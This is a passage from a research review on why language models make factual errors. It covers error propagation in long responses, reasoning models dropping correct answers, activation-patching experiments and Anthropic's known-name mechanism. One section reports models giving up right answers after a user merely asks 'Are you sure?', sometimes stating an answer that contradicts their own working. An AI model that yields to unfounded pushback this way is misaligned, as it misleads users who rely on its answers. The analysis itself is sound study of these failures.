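- **Error propagation:** They introduced an error into the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the second sentence was 91.5 percent, compared with 92.0 percent without the error. Across all the sentences after the first, it was slightly higher with the error, at 91.2 instead of 90.8 percent.
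- **Longer input:** They asked for a section on the person's early life followed by 200 words on their career. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, accuracy in the career section hardly changed, from 92.5 to 92.3 percent.
- **Exhausted knowledge:** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, it went from 82.5 to 85.4 percent.

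Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhausted knowledge is the main cause. The topic experiment supports this, but less familiar details are also harder to check. Their checker agreed with human reviewers on 89 percent of facts. If it wrongly rejected obscure details more often than well-known ones, part of the difference could come from the checker's errors.

One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. In the 100-word version, it wrote that he held that post from February 2010. The model could evidently produce a different date for the same event, so it hadn't simply run out of facts.

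Their propagation test also covers only one kind of error, the kind that needs little support from later text, such as a wrong date of birth in a biography. It doesn't cover errors that need a false justification, as when a model denies that a number is prime and then almost inevitably gives a false factor. The test therefore doesn't contradict the snowballing study, but it suggests that many factual errors have little effect on the accuracy of the text that follows.

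### Does one false claim make the next more likely?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, gives earlier errors a much larger role. He studied 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and used Claude with web search to check their claims. In all but a few cases, accuracy fell significantly over the course of a response. For the Qwen3 models on general knowledge topics, the results were as follows (the last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate):

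| Model size | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

Each larger model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of a response than the next smaller one. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, because their rate of unsupported claims rises more in relative terms. But they start from a much lower rate, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger relative rise. The rate rises by 9 percentage points for the smallest model and by 15 to 23 for the others, with no upward trend by size among those others.

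He also found that in Qwen3-8B, a claim was unsupported about 50 percent of the time when it followed an unsupported claim and 29 percent when it followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08.

Chakrabarti's result is closer than it looks to that of Zhao and colleagues, who describe the link between neighbouring errors as weak, with a correlation of about 0.1. Chakrabarti's percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.2. For a model like GPT-4o, which gets roughly 9 percent of its facts wrong, even a correlation of 0.1 would mean an error rate of about 19 percent after an error, more than twice the 9 percent otherwise.

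The disagreement is mainly about the cause. Neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure topic, so a model that doesn't know the topic will get several of them wrong even if no error leads to another. Chakrabarti tries to rule out this explanation by using only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, but a single response can still move from a well-known topic to an obscure one. Zhao and colleagues changed the earlier error and found almost no effect. This is stronger evidence, but only about the kind of error they tested.

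In an intervention, Chakrabarti also had a stronger model score the same possible next tokens. When the two models disagreed sharply, his program lowered the probability of tokens on which they disagreed unusually strongly or weakly, while keeping the average disagreement the same. After a first unsupported claim, this reduced the rate of further ones by 35 to 74 percent in six models. These figures use the best of several settings for each model, and the stronger model may have supplied knowledge that the weaker one lacked. The intervention shows that later errors are avoidable, but not that the first error caused them. The study has a single author, and no human has checked a sample of Claude's verdicts.

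### Which explanations predict an abrupt tip?

Snowballing predicts the most abrupt change. A response can be correct until it makes one false claim, then make several more in a row to support it. The false claims should become less frequent once the subject changes. If the model is imitating its earlier errors, accuracy should decline faster and faster, because each new error raises the risk of another. LeCun's formula predicts when the first error will come, but it treats errors as independent, so it doesn't explain why a response would turn from mostly correct to mostly wrong.

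If a response goes wrong because the model runs out of knowledge, accuracy should decline gradually when the model knows some facts about the subject well, some vaguely and others not at all. Accuracy could still drop sharply within a single response, for example if the model has learned only five facts about a little-known chemist and the user asks for 500 words.

The average accuracy at each position can't show whether individual responses turn suddenly from true to false, because the average would decline smoothly even if every response did so at a different point. The averages do limit how common lasting turns can be. If text after a turn is 80 percent wrong, and these turns alone account for the higher error rate in GPT-4o's longer biographies, then only about 7 percent of the additional text would come after a turn.

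The link between neighbouring errors is also too weak to keep most responses wrong for long. After an unsupported claim, Qwen3-8B has a 50 percent chance of making another. If the risk depends only on the previous claim, it makes two unsupported claims in a row on average. With no link and a constant risk of 29 percent, the average would be 1.4. A response that stays wrong for many sentences therefore needs a stronger cause, such as a false claim that the rest of the response has to support or a subject about which the model has learned almost nothing.

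## Reasoning models that reach the right answer and then drop it

The long working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer can include false starts, checks and second thoughts, often introduced by a word like "Wait". Sometimes a second thought replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked which species would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. Partway through its working, the model correctly answered krill. Its final answer was herring, although according to its own explanation herring would increase.

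Researchers use the term *overthinking* for reasoning that continues after the model has reached the right answer. Much of it is harmless repetition. Sometimes the model changes its answer for a few sentences and then changes it back. It can also abandon the right answer permanently, as in the krill example, or finish its reasoning with the right answer and then state a different one.

### Following the answer through the working

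To find out what a model would answer partway through, researchers interrupt it and force a reply. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence:

1. The model writes its complete working.
2. The researchers cut the working after a given sentence, then add the marker that normally ends it and the opening of an answer, such as an empty answer box.
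3. They record what the model puts there.
4. They repeat this for every other sentence.

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forking tokens by letting the model continue normally from each point. Forcing the model to answer immediately takes less compute, but it shows the model's answer at that point rather than the one it would eventually reach.

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all of them open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. For the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the answers changed as follows:

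| Task | Cases with no lasting change | Lasting changes per case | Brief changes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Maths problems | 24% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 0.02 | 0.1 |

They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of cases overall, and that it wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. But "decide early" describes some tasks much better than others. The overall figure includes the tool task, where the answer almost never changed, whereas in maths about three quarters of the answers changed at least once. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it wrote any working would have lowered its accuracy by 60 percentage points in maths and 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

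A brief change lasts at most three sentences before the earlier answer returns. The models made about three per reasoning trace in the multiple-choice and maths tasks, though this count is slightly inflated because a sequence like A, B, A, B, A counts as three. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers recorded the most probable answer each time in both tasks. The two answers may have been nearly tied, or the model, when forced to reply, may have given an option that the last sentence happened to discuss.

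These figures count changes of any kind, including from wrong to right, so they don't show how often a model drops a correct answer.

Other measurements depend on what counts as reaching an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looks for the first point at which a trial answer matches the final one, and finds that 41 to 52 percent of the reasoning comes after it. The answer could still change after that point and then change back. *DyCon* (2026) uses another model to find where the correct answer first appears in the text. The median position was 33 percent of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

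On some tasks, researchers can predict a model's final answer before it begins its working. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states, on five small models and four kinds of yes/no question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.99 or higher for questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, got about a third of these questions wrong, so a probe that only detected the true answer couldn't have scored that well. The model's wrong answers must have been predictable from the start too, which means few of them came from the model changing its answer partway through.

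On logic problems, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Working through the problem also helped most on these, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65 to 90 percent. A model that has to work out its answer has more chances to reach the right one and then switch to a wrong one.

### How often do models abandon a right answer?

Caldarella and colleagues forced a reply after every line of working and checked it against the correct answer. They used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AIME 2025, an American maths competition:

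| Model and test | Right without working | Right at the end | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

The models gained far more by reasoning than they lost by reconsidering, even though the last column looks alarming. The first two columns show that the working raised accuracy by 19 to 33 percentage points. The AIME figures rest on very few problems, since the competition has only 30.

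The last column probably overstates how often a model had really found the answer. The researchers used the answer key to pick out the first correct reply, and long reasoning gives a model many chances to be right by luck. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged 125 lines. If a model had only a 5 percent chance of answering correctly at each interruption, and its replies were independent, 30 interruptions would produce at least one correct answer 79 percent of the time. The model would then count as having reached the answer and dropped it, although it was unlikely to give that answer at any one interruption.

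Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck does not explain why models reach a right answer and then drop it. In their experiments with questions about images, models lost a right answer in 24 percent of the solved cases when they had to write the answer themselves, but in only 11 percent when they chose from a list, even though lucky guesses should be more common with a list. The argument is reasonable, but questions without a list may also be harder and lead to longer reasoning, which would give the models more chances both to reach the right answer and to lose it.

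Forcing many replies at each point avoids this problem by measuring how likely the model is to give the right answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) forced 100 replies after roughly every 1,000 tokens of reasoning on AIME 2025 problems, using a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In runs that ended correctly, the share of right replies mostly rose, with occasional reversals. In runs that ended wrongly, the share went up and down but stayed low. Most of these failures therefore don't look like cases where the model had the right answer and dropped it. The result covers only one small model and one set of problems, but it is the best available check on single forced replies.

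### Counting repairs as well as losses

For their main analysis in *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every place where the working itself states a possible answer, rather than forcing replies. People who checked a sample agreed with about 94 percent of the language model's findings. The study covered eight open models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems.

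More than 90 percent of the reconsiderations left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2 percent changed it from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first stated answer and the final one, depending on the model. Changes from right to wrong must therefore have been even rarer than changes from wrong to right, at least on average over the five sets.

A small net gain can result from larger changes in both directions. If 3 more runs in 100 end correctly, the model may have corrected 3 wrong answers and dropped no right ones, or corrected 8 and dropped 5. The second case is less likely with these models because so few reconsiderations changed anything.

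Models lose a right answer in 20 to 33 percent of cases in one study but rarely in the other. This is partly because Kang and colleagues count single reconsiderations, while Caldarella and colleagues count whole questions. But the main reason is probably that most of the lost answers in *Thinking Past the Answer* appeared only in forced replies, and the model never proposed them itself.

Forced replies are more reliable just after a model has stated an answer. When Kang and colleagues cut off the reasoning there and asked for a final reply, the model gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5 percent of runs. These cases were especially stable, because they had chosen runs that ended correctly and repeated the correct answer more than six times. Early in the reasoning, or when the model is between two competing ideas, a forced reply may be little more than a guess.

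Stopping a model early can keep it from dropping a right answer, but it also prevents the model from correcting a wrong one. Kang and colleagues' method stops the model once it has produced a plausible answer. It reduced token use by 24.5 percent and accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the model when the answer it gave if forced to answer immediately had stayed the same for five lines, and accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent.

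They also report that this rule increased the share of lost answers from 10.1 to 18.4 percent, but that can't be right by their own definition. Accuracy plus the share of lost answers equals the share of questions that the model answered correctly at some point. Stopping earlier can't increase that total, yet it rises from 76.6 to 82.7 percent in their results. The fall in accuracy is therefore the more trustworthy result.

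### Why a model gives up a right answer

A model can abandon a correct answer because it makes a new mistake while checking. In one of Caldarella and colleagues' examples, a model had correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture. It then wrongly described two bricks as missing on the right side and arrived at five. The arithmetic after that was consistent, so the wrong answer came entirely from the false observation. A non-reasoning model builds on an earlier error in a similar way, except that here the model already had the right answer.

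Another language model classified 4,842 such failures on image questions. Most involved misreading the image or drawing an unjustified conclusion. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and test. The mix of errors may be different for text-only problems.

According to *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), a model may also find the correct answer early and discard it while trying other approaches. However, the paper also suggests that an earlier answer is more likely to be right if the model returns to it.

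Longer reasoning tends to end in wrong answers more often. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and falls. But models also write more when a problem is hard, so the extra length may not be what causes the errors. Similarly, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that speculative ideas are more common in failed reasoning and come later in it, and suggests that models may turn to speculation after their earlier attempts have failed.

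### When the working is right and the final answer is wrong

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but gives a wrong one in its response. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering any new evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and concluded that C was correct, then gave D as its answer.

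Qwen3-32B eventually switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 67 of 700 general-knowledge questions. In 34 of these cases, about half, its working still supported the right answer when it first switched. With reasoning turned off, the share was 13 percent. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates this mismatch between working and answer.

With reasoning turned off, the model switched on 179 questions, and in 23 of those cases the text before the reply still contained the right answer. With reasoning on, these mismatches rose only from 23 to 34, while the other switches fell from 156 to 33. Reasoning mainly protected the model from being talked out of a right answer, so mismatches make up a larger share of the remaining switches.

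The labels seem fairly sound. GPT-4o independently judged 100 of the mismatches and agreed with the labels in 86 cases, finding no clear conclusion in another 13. But the samples from other models are small, with 9 to 21 switches each.

These mismatches are also direct evidence that a forced reply can differ from a model's actual answer. In 84 percent of Qwen3-32B's mismatches, the correct letter was the most probable one immediately after the working, so a forced reply would have been correct where the user received a wrong answer. The problem was worst when the user had suggested a particular wrong letter. Li, Krishnan and Padman suspect that attention to this letter overrides the working, but they didn't test this by changing the attention. Some mismatches could also be due to chance if the model sampled its replies.

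Having the model rewrite its answer to agree with its working doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried this, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell by 2.6 points. They attribute the drop to the working, which under pressure contains the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much a single wrong conclusion matters. He gave models school-level maths problems together with correct worked steps, but changed the closing line to a wrong answer. The models then had to answer the problem:

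| Model | Accuracy with a right closing line | Accuracy with a wrong closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 94% |

In a related test, the 3B model got 95 percent right when the steps were wrong but the closing line gave the correct answer. The small models mostly copied the stated answer, regardless of the steps.

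The largest model almost always ignored the false line. Size may not be the only reason, because Garcia used a more forceful version of the wrong ending for the 3B and 7B models than for the two larger ones. The 32B model could also solve 30 percent of the problems with no steps, compared with about 5 percent for the smaller ones.

Garcia supplied the worked steps, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model writes a wrong closing line after correct steps of its own. It does suggest that once a small model has written a wrong closing line, the correct steps above it do little to stop the model from giving the wrong answer. The same tendency may also explain some of the brief changes that Datta and colleagues found. A small model forced to answer just after its reasoning mentions option B may repeat B, even though it would have rejected B two sentences later.

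## What changing a model's internal states shows

A response that has gone wrong sometimes recovers. Reasoning models often return to an earlier answer within a few sentences, and many false passages in ordinary responses last only a phrase. Some researchers nevertheless describe wrong answers as a basin that a model enters easily and rarely leaves. They test this by overwriting part of the model's internal state while it writes and checking whether the answer changes.

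### How activation patching works

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, gave the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B the unfinished sentence "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". Sometimes the model continued with Naypyidaw, which is right, and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital. *Activation patching* uses such a pair of runs as follows:

1. The researcher records the residual stream of both runs at every layer and every step.
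2. The researcher returns to the wrong run and chooses one layer and one step.
3. At that point, the vector from the right run replaces the vector at the newest position.
4. The remaining layers compute from the new vector, and the model continues writing by itself.
5. The researcher checks whether the answer is now right.

Copying a vector from the right run into the wrong one is meant to repair the answer, and copying in the other direction is meant to spoil it. At step 0 the model has read only the prompt, and by step 1 it has also read the first token it produced.

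If repair works much more often than running the model again, the copied vector must have influenced the answer. A failed repair is harder to interpret because the patch replaces only one vector. If the response already contains the first token of "Yangon", the patch leaves that token in place, and the most natural continuation is still the rest of the name.

### Akarlar's experiment

Akarlar wrote 61 prompts, including 14 plain factual ones, 14 with a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe") and 22 about invented things such as a "Krasnov Effect". The model completed each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. A program sorted the completions into right, wrong and neither by searching them for expected words.

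For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two right and two wrong completions. These included 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise but only 8 of the 22 about invented things, where the model made something up in about 89 percent of all completions. (The paper's summary table has 13 false-premise prompts, but its full list has 12, and only 12 fits the total of 27.)

Akarlar then compared the next-token probabilities in right and wrong runs. They were identical at step 0 because the runs shared the same prompt. They differed clearly at step 1 for 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, and at step 2 for the other two, both arithmetic problems. Akarlar concludes that the first token sets the model on a right or wrong course.

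By step 1, however, the runs usually contain different first tokens, so the model is continuing different texts. Most of the prompts also ask for an immediate answer. In the Myanmar example, the first token is already part of one city's name or the other's, so no correct text comes before the error.

One of Akarlar's examples doesn't fit an early commitment very well. After the false premise about the Amazon, a run that counted as right began "it is called the Amazon River", which followed the premise, and only later stated that the river does not flow through Europe.

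For the patching, Akarlar used 8 of the 27 prompts with three trials each, which gives 24 trials per condition. Patching at step 1 in each of the 28 layers had these results:

| | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling a right run | 87.5% (layer 20) | 68.5% |
| Repairing a wrong run | 33.3% (layer 24) | 16.0% |

Rerunning the prompt without a patch gave a right answer 10.4 percent of the time. Patching a wrong run with a vector from another wrong run, or from a right run on a different prompt, gave a right answer 12.5 percent of the time. Akarlar infers that wrong answers form a stable basin, while a right answer is easy to disturb at any step.

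### Do the results show a stable basin?

All of these comparisons concern repair. To judge the 87.5 percent, we need to know how often the restarted right runs would have ended wrong without a patch, which the paper doesn't report. It describes the lowest spoiling rate, 54.2 percent, as five times the baseline rate of right answers, but this compares how often patched runs are wrong with how often unpatched runs are right.

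Another part of the experiment provides a rough substitute. Akarlar also patched layer 20 at each step from 0 to 4, and spoiling stayed between 58 and 67 percent. But at step 0 the right and wrong runs have identical states, so the patch replaces a vector with a copy of itself. If more than half of the answers were wrong after a patch that changed nothing, the model probably answers these prompts wrongly most of the time even without a patch.

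The paper's list of completions also supports this. Across all 27 prompts, 55 percent of the completions were wrong and 32 percent were right. The 10.4 percent baseline suggests that right answers were even rarer for the eight prompts in the patching experiment. If those were the eight prompts with the fewest right answers in the list, about 80 percent of their completions would have been wrong.

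This matters because a patch can produce the reported asymmetry without any basin. Suppose the patch only disturbs the run, so that the model in effect answers afresh, and fresh answers are wrong 65 percent of the time and right 10 percent. Patching would then appear to spoil correct runs in 65 percent of trials and repair wrong ones in 10 percent.

The results for the best layers, 20 and 24, also look like luck. If the true spoiling rate were 68.5 percent in every layer, the rates measured over 24 trials would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and the actual figure was 9.1. If all 28 layers had the same true rates, the highest results would typically be around 87 percent for spoiling and 31 percent for repair, very close to what Akarlar found.

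Akarlar's repeated measurements of one condition, layer 20 at step 1, show how noisy the rates are:

| Part of the experiment | Repair | Spoiling |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 58 to 67% |
| Comparison of longer and shorter patches | 12.5% | 58.3% |

Akarlar uses the last of these comparisons as evidence that leaving the basin takes sustained intervention. Patching four steps in a row raised the repair rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent, or from 3 to 8 of 24 trials, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Spoiling also rose, from 58.3 to 75 percent, so longer patches may just have more influence in either direction.

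Akarlar acknowledges that the samples are small and that the results aren't corrected for testing 28 layers, and recommends at least 100 trials per condition. The most useful addition would be to restart correct runs from the same step without a patch. If they nearly always stayed correct, a patch that turned 60 or 70 percent of correct runs wrong would have a real effect.

### What the prompt determines

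Akarlar also used a probe to predict how often the model would answer each prompt wrongly, based on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. The predictions correlated with the actual error rates at r = 0.776, where 1 would be perfect. None of 1,000 attempts with randomly shuffled error rates produced as high a correlation.

The probe seems mainly to have detected the type of prompt. Prompts about invented things had high error rates and arithmetic problems had low ones, so a probe that could distinguish these types would predict the error rates fairly well. Within a single type, the probe's predictions were much worse. The correlation was −0.05 for invented things, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual prompts, and none differs reliably from zero.

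Johnson and Huo's layer analysis of Pythia-12B also found a preference for right or wrong content before the model produced its first word. In Akarlar's data, 27 prompts led to both right and wrong answers from exactly the same state, which suggests that the state after the prompt can affect the probability of a right answer without determining the outcome. The prompt could still determine the outcome under greedy decoding.

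### When the right first token isn't enough

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested whether correcting the first token corrects the answer, as it should if that token determines the whole answer. The test used eight open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 short factual questions under greedy decoding and got between 14 and 28 percent right.

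The researchers treated a case as a failure if the first token of the expected answer wasn't the model's top choice, leaving aside punctuation and similar tokens. They then edited the final state, from which the model computes its scores. Let $h$ be this state and $u$ the direction of the right token's vector, scaled to length 1. The dot product $h\cdot u$ measures how strongly the state supports the right token. The edit sets this support to $T$, its median level when the same model answers correctly:

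$$h' = h + (T - h\cdot u)\,u.$$

For example, let $h = (3, 1)$, and let the right token have the vector $(0, 2)$ and the wrong one $(2, 0.2)$. The scores are 2 for the right token and 6.2 for the wrong one, so the model chooses the wrong one. The direction $u$ is $(0, 1)$, and $h\cdot u = 1$. With $T = 4$, the state becomes $(3, 4)$ and the scores become 8 and 6.8, so the model now chooses the right token. The wrong token's score also rises, because its vector has a small positive component along $u$. The edit could fail if the wrong token had a higher score to begin with.

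During generation, the edit produced the right first token in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of failures, depending on the model. But the full answer was right in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent. Here are five of the eight models (the last column is calculated from the paper's counts):

| Model | Right first token after the edit | Right full answer after the edit | Right full answer when the model chose the right first token itself |
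|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.7% | 30.5% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 92.5% | 35.1% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 38.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 33.0% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0% | 33.9% | 88% |

The success with the first token is not very surprising, since the researchers used the known answer to make the edit. A random change of the same size almost never worked, so the direction of the edit matters. But someone who doesn't already know the answer can't use this edit to correct the model.

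The models' failure to complete the answer is more informative. The edit comes after the last layer, so it changes only which first token the model chooses. This amounts to giving the model the right first token and letting it finish, which is the test needed to check whether the models knew the answer in the commitment failures in Yeom and colleagues' study. In most cases, the models couldn't finish correctly. The success rate is probably even lower for longer names, because a one-token answer is complete once its first token is right.

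When a model chooses the right first token by itself, the rest of the answer is usually right too. But a model that has learned a name well is likely to produce all of it, so this pattern doesn't show that the first token causes the rest to be right. Although a wrong first token can rule out a right answer, the right one can't supply information that the model hasn't learned.

Ruscio and Thompson also looked for the right token in the middle layers, by computing what the model would write if it stopped there. In 23 to 42 percent of failures, the right token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. Two other methods gave broadly similar rates, but all three found the right token in only 10 to 16 percent of failures. When the researchers matched failures by how far the right token had lagged behind, the edit corrected the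 first token 7 to 16 percentage points less often where the right token was readable in the middle layers.

A separate experiment used activation patching to correct the first token before the model wrote it. The researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, such as "Q:" and "Question:". They copied the residual stream from the end of the successful prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, into the failing run. This produced the right first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the copied state came from a different question.

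A model that is about to give a wrong first token can still be made to give a different one, even late in its computation. The evidence comes from only 18 to 45 pairs per model, and the copied state came from a run that was about to give the right answer.

Copying only the attention outputs of the late layers worked in 24 to 64 percent of cases, but in six of the eight models this was not reliably better than copying them from a different question. Copying the outputs of the *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), the other part of each layer, worked in 50 to 90 percent and was clearly better in every model. These results therefore don't single out the late layers' attention as the source of support for the right answer, though attention in earlier layers may still have brought the relevant information together.

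An earlier version of the study had a coding error that rescaled the final state twice, and the top choice it reconstructed for one Qwen model matched the model's real one only 16 percent of the time. That version concluded that the edit almost never worked in this model. In the corrected version, which also changed the prompts, the edit works in about 90 percent of failures. Ruscio and Thompson disclose the changes, but the error is a good reason to wait for replications of experiments like these.

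### Basins that appear on some tasks and not on others

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) defines a basin as a ball around the average internal state that a model produces for uninformative prompts such as "The" or "Hello". A state inside the ball depends little on what the user asked. If every later layer multiplies the state's distance to the centre by at most $\alpha < 1$, the state can't escape, and after $k$ layers its distance is at most $\alpha^k$ times the starting value. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ten layers reduce the distance to at most 35 percent of that value.

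The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the shrinking happens, which would have to be shown in real models. It also covers only the layers that compute a single token. For the next token, the model starts again at the first layer with a longer text, so a trap of this kind could make it choose one wrong token without keeping the rest of the response wrong.

To look for basins in practice, Cherukuri and Varshney measured how well a state's distance from the centres of the right and wrong states tells the two groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best layer of each model scored as follows:

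| Task | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several steps (MuSiQue) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short factual questions (HaluEval) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

They report no basin for summaries in any of the four models, and none for claim checking in Gemma or the smaller Llama. Of the tasks tested, summaries are the most like a long response, so the lack of a basin there is a problem for using basins to explain why responses turn from correct to wrong.

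Cherukuri and Varshney argue that a question with one right answer gives wrong states a single place to collapse to, while a summary can be right in many ways. Common misconceptions should be hard to separate too, because the model has learned the wrong answer as firmly as a right one. But two larger models, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, showed nearly the reverse pattern, with separation scores of 0.94 on misconceptions and only 0.57 and 0.70 on short factual questions, where Cherukuri and Varshney found no basin. In their discussion, they also put the misconception scores near 0.5 for all models, which contradicts their results.

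In the smaller Llama, right and wrong answers to the multi-step questions separated perfectly after the first layer, before the model could have done much to work out whether an answer was true. The two groups may therefore differ in something superficial, such as length or wording. The prompt template for both sets of questions also includes a ready-made answer, so the internal states may come from a model reading a false answer rather than writing one.

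To test for causation, Cherukuri and Varshney changed the model's states while it was writing, pushing them towards the centre of the group associated with wrong responses. This raised the estimated probability of a hallucination, but the estimate came from a classifier trained to distinguish those states from the ones associated with correct responses. Moving a state towards the wrong group would therefore tend to raise the estimate even if the text contained no more false claims. People would have to check the text to find out whether it did. The test also used only five prompts.

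Akarlar also had difficulty using detection to control a model's answers. In preliminary experiments, a direction in the model's states distinguished wrong from right answers about 80 percent of the time. Removing that direction while the model was writing didn't prevent wrong answers, and the signal returned within two or three steps. Akarlar takes this as a sign of a basin, but it would also happen if the direction were a by-product of the wrong answer rather than a cause of it.

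### Known names and "I don't know"

The most specific account of why a model invents facts comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time the company's lightweight production model. They looked for *features*, patterns in the internal states that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person's name. As VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains, they found a mechanism that works roughly like this:

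1. By default, part of the model pushes it to decline to answer.
2. When the model recognises a name it knows something about, other features become active and suppress this default.
3. The model then answers the question.
4. If it recognises the name but hasn't learned the particular fact, the default can stay suppressed, and the model makes something up.

This helps explain why a model may refuse a question about an unknown person but confidently give false details about a famous one. Lise Meitner is well known, so her name would probably suppress the default refusal. If a user asks which memoir she published in 1951, the model may invent a title even though it has learned nothing about such a book.

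Another group reached a similar result with *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break internal states down into simpler components. Their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (ICLR 2025), identifies directions in the states that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Strengthening or weakening these directions could make models refuse questions about names they recognised, or invent details about names they didn't. Because this changed what the models wrote, it is better evidence of a cause than a classifier's predictions from their states.

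An important limitation of Anthropic's method is that it reads features from a replacement model, which only approximates the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe this model in a companion paper. It substitutes easier-to-read components for the MLPs but not for attention, so the method is less suited to testing whether competition for attention causes errors.

Later work on another model suggests that an internal signal of missing knowledge doesn't reliably lead to a refusal. In the forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 percent accuracy, with both kinds weighted equally. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions.

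In Anthropic's account, a model starts inventing an answer when a recognised name wrongly switches off its default of declining. In the Llama experiment, the model's internal states contained the information that the question had no answer in most cases, but the model answered anyway. The two findings are compatible, because an unanswerable question can contain a familiar name. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. But the Llama result means a "known name" signal is probably only one of several things that determine whether a model declines.

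### Why these experiments don't explain timing

The known-name mechanism fits the view that models run out of knowledge, because if a famous name suppresses the default of declining to answer throughout a biography, the model will keep writing after it has used up the facts it learned. But a signal that stays on from the first sentence can't by itself explain why the first error comes in the third. To test the mechanism's role, researchers would have to track the relevant features from sentence to sentence, then weaken them just before the first error to see whether the model stops or writes that it doesn't know. The studies here looked at whether a model answers a question at all, or at the first few tokens of an answer.

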